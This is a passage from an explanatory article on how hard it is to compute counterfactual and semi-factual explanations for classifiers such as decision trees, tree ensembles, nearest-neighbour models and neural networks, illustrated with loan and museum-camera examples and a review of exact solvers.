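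|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | easy | easy | easy |
| Decision tree | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear models or trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | beyond NP |
| Neural network | NP-complete | NP-complete | beyond NP |
| Nearest neighbours | NP-complete | no result listed | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, Manhattan distance | NP-complete | no result listed | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | easy for a fixed number of neighbours | no result listed | NP-hard |

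A single decision tree is easy to search because each of its final branches, or leaves, corresponds to a short list of answers. For each leaf that leads to approval, the program counts how many of the query's answers would have to change, and the smallest count is the distance to the counterfactual. In an ensemble, the program has to choose one leaf from every tree, and the chosen leaves can't require contradictory answers. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each allow about 10^150 combinations.

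The museum example shows that both searches are hard for tree ensembles. An ensemble can have one small tree for each of the m corridors, which votes for approval if that corridor has a camera, and m − 1 trees that always vote against. A majority then approves only if every corridor has a camera. The approved plan with the fewest cameras is both the nearest to the plan with no cameras and the farthest from the plan with a camera in every room.

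For decision trees, a program can easily find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, by dropping features one at a time. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, even for a single tree. Artelt and colleagues list sufficient reasons as easy for decision trees, but this is true only of the first of these problems.

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the choice of distance can make the search easy or hard. Suppose the lender gives each applicant the class of the closest training case. Under Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two cases form a straight line, so the region closer to F than to any refused case has straight sides. Finding the point in that region nearest to the query is a standard problem. The program solves one such problem for each approved case and gets distances of 2.12 for F and 2.55 for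 both G and H. F's distance is the smallest, so the counterfactual is (4.5, 5.5), halfway between E and F.

The number of regions grows as more neighbours are used. With three neighbours and 1,000 cases, half of them approved, there can be about 62 million regions. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2025 that the exponential growth with the number of neighbours is unavoidable under a standard assumption about a related network problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that assumption, but the hypothesis has been refuted. This removes one argument for the assumption but doesn't show that the assumption is false.

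Under Manhattan distance, the search is NP-complete even with one training case in each class, if there are many features. Changing a feature helps fully only if the input moves all the way to the other case's value for that feature. The program must therefore choose which features to change, which is another knapsack problem.

### Settling for an approximate answer

If the nearest input is too hard to find, a lender might accept one that is provably not much farther away, but finding that can also be hard. For neural networks and Manhattan distance, Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Weng and co-workers that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding an input whose distance is within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest. Here n is the number of neurons, so the factor is about 7 for 1,000 neurons.

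Artelt and colleagues' own theorems seem much stronger. They cover binary inputs and the penalised objective, which adds the weighted distance to the squared prediction error. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a factor of 2^(p(n)) of the minimum, where n is the model's size and p is any polynomial. This holds for tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour models and neural networks with one hidden layer.

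The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a model that outputs 0 if an input satisfies all the conditions and at least M otherwise. The requested output is 0. Suppose the problem has ten variables, which the model represents with 20 yes-or-no inputs, so that the distance is at most 20. To rule out a guarantee within a factor of 1,000, set

M = √(20 · 1,000) + 1 ≈ 142.4.

If a solution exists, the best total is at most 20, so the algorithm must return a total of at most 20,000. But an input that fails any condition has a squared error of at least 142.4², or about 20,280. The algorithm must therefore return a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

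Distance hardly matters in this proof, because the difficulty is in finding *any* input with the requested output. A lender with an approved case on record already has one. With d yes-or-no features, that case differs from the query in at most d features, and the nearest approved input differs in at least one. The recorded case is therefore at most d times as far away as the nearest approved input, so the exponential gap cannot arise. The older theorem is more relevant to such a lender because it limits how well an algorithm can approximate the distance itself.

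Artelt and colleagues know of no such results for semi-factuals and call for some. The museum example provides one for neural networks. The starting plan has a camera in every room, so the distance to another plan is the number of cameras removed. The plan remains approved only if no corridor joins two rooms without cameras. Finding the largest set of rooms that can go without cameras is the independent set problem, which Alfano and colleagues use in their hardness proof. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the largest set, so none can guarantee a fixed fraction of the greatest distance.

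### What a plausibility condition adds

Adding a plausibility condition can make an easy search hard. Artelt and colleagues report that Amir and co-workers (2024) add a test that labels each input plausible or implausible. If the test is a neural network, finding the nearest plausible counterfactual is NP-complete even for a linear model.

In the museum example, suppose a linear classifier approves any plan with at least one camera, and the plausibility network accepts only plans that cover every corridor. The classifier is trivial, but the nearest plausible approved plan to the empty one is still the plan that covers every corridor with the fewest cameras. Requiring plausibility also moves the problem of finding the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model from easy to beyond NP.

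Simpler conditions avoid this problem. With a linear model and the rule that an applicant must lie within 0.5 of a training case, the program solves one small problem for each of the eight discs and keeps the nearest result. Artelt and Hammer's search through separate ellipsoids works the same way.

### Published counterfactuals may not be the nearest

Most methods in use don't solve the search exactly. Gradient methods follow the slope of the model's score, while evolutionary methods repeatedly alter and combine candidates. Artelt and colleagues point out that such methods usually return an input with the required prediction, but without a guarantee that it is the nearest. Running the classifier once confirms the prediction, but confirming that the input is the nearest means ruling out every closer one.

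A search that moves in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and stops when the prediction changes, can miss the nearest input with a different prediction. Suppose the lender also approves anyone with an income of at least 5. For an applicant at (4, 3), who scores −11, the search stops at (5, 4.33), which is 1.67 away. The model approves this point because of its income, but it would also approve (5, 3), which is only 1 away. The point the search found is therefore not a counterfactual as the formula defines it, and an applicant who relied on it would save 1.33 more than necessary.

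The training set allows a partial check that takes little compute. The nearest input overall can't be farther away than the native counterfactual, so a method that returns something farther has missed the nearest input. A method that passes this check may still have missed it. For semi-factuals, the answer should be at least as far away as the farthest training case with the same prediction.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers should often aim for a reasonable explanation instead of the best one, since inexact answers have proved useful. For example, a lender can tell applicants that a change would have led to approval without calling it the smallest such change. Artelt and colleagues conclude that some types of classifier may be unsuitable where the smallest change matters.

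### Exact solvers

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and exact solvers are often much faster. They translate the search into logical conditions or equations and rule out large groups of inputs at once. Barceló and colleagues tested integer quadratic programming and SAT solving on classifiers that use only the nearest case. With hundreds of features and thousands of cases, the solvers found explanations in under two minutes, even for NP-hard versions of the search.

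In one example, a classifier recognises a handwritten 4, and the closest image it labels a 9 differs in 13 of the 784 black-or-white pixels. There are about 6 × 10^27 ways to choose 13 pixels, so trying them all would have been impossible.

These experiments are preliminary and use only 784 pixels, whereas even a 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. For continuous features, some methods can prove that an answer is the nearest if the problem is convex, meaning that a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Artelt and colleagues describe the non-convex case as open, so for many gradient methods nobody knows how far the published answers are from the nearest ones.
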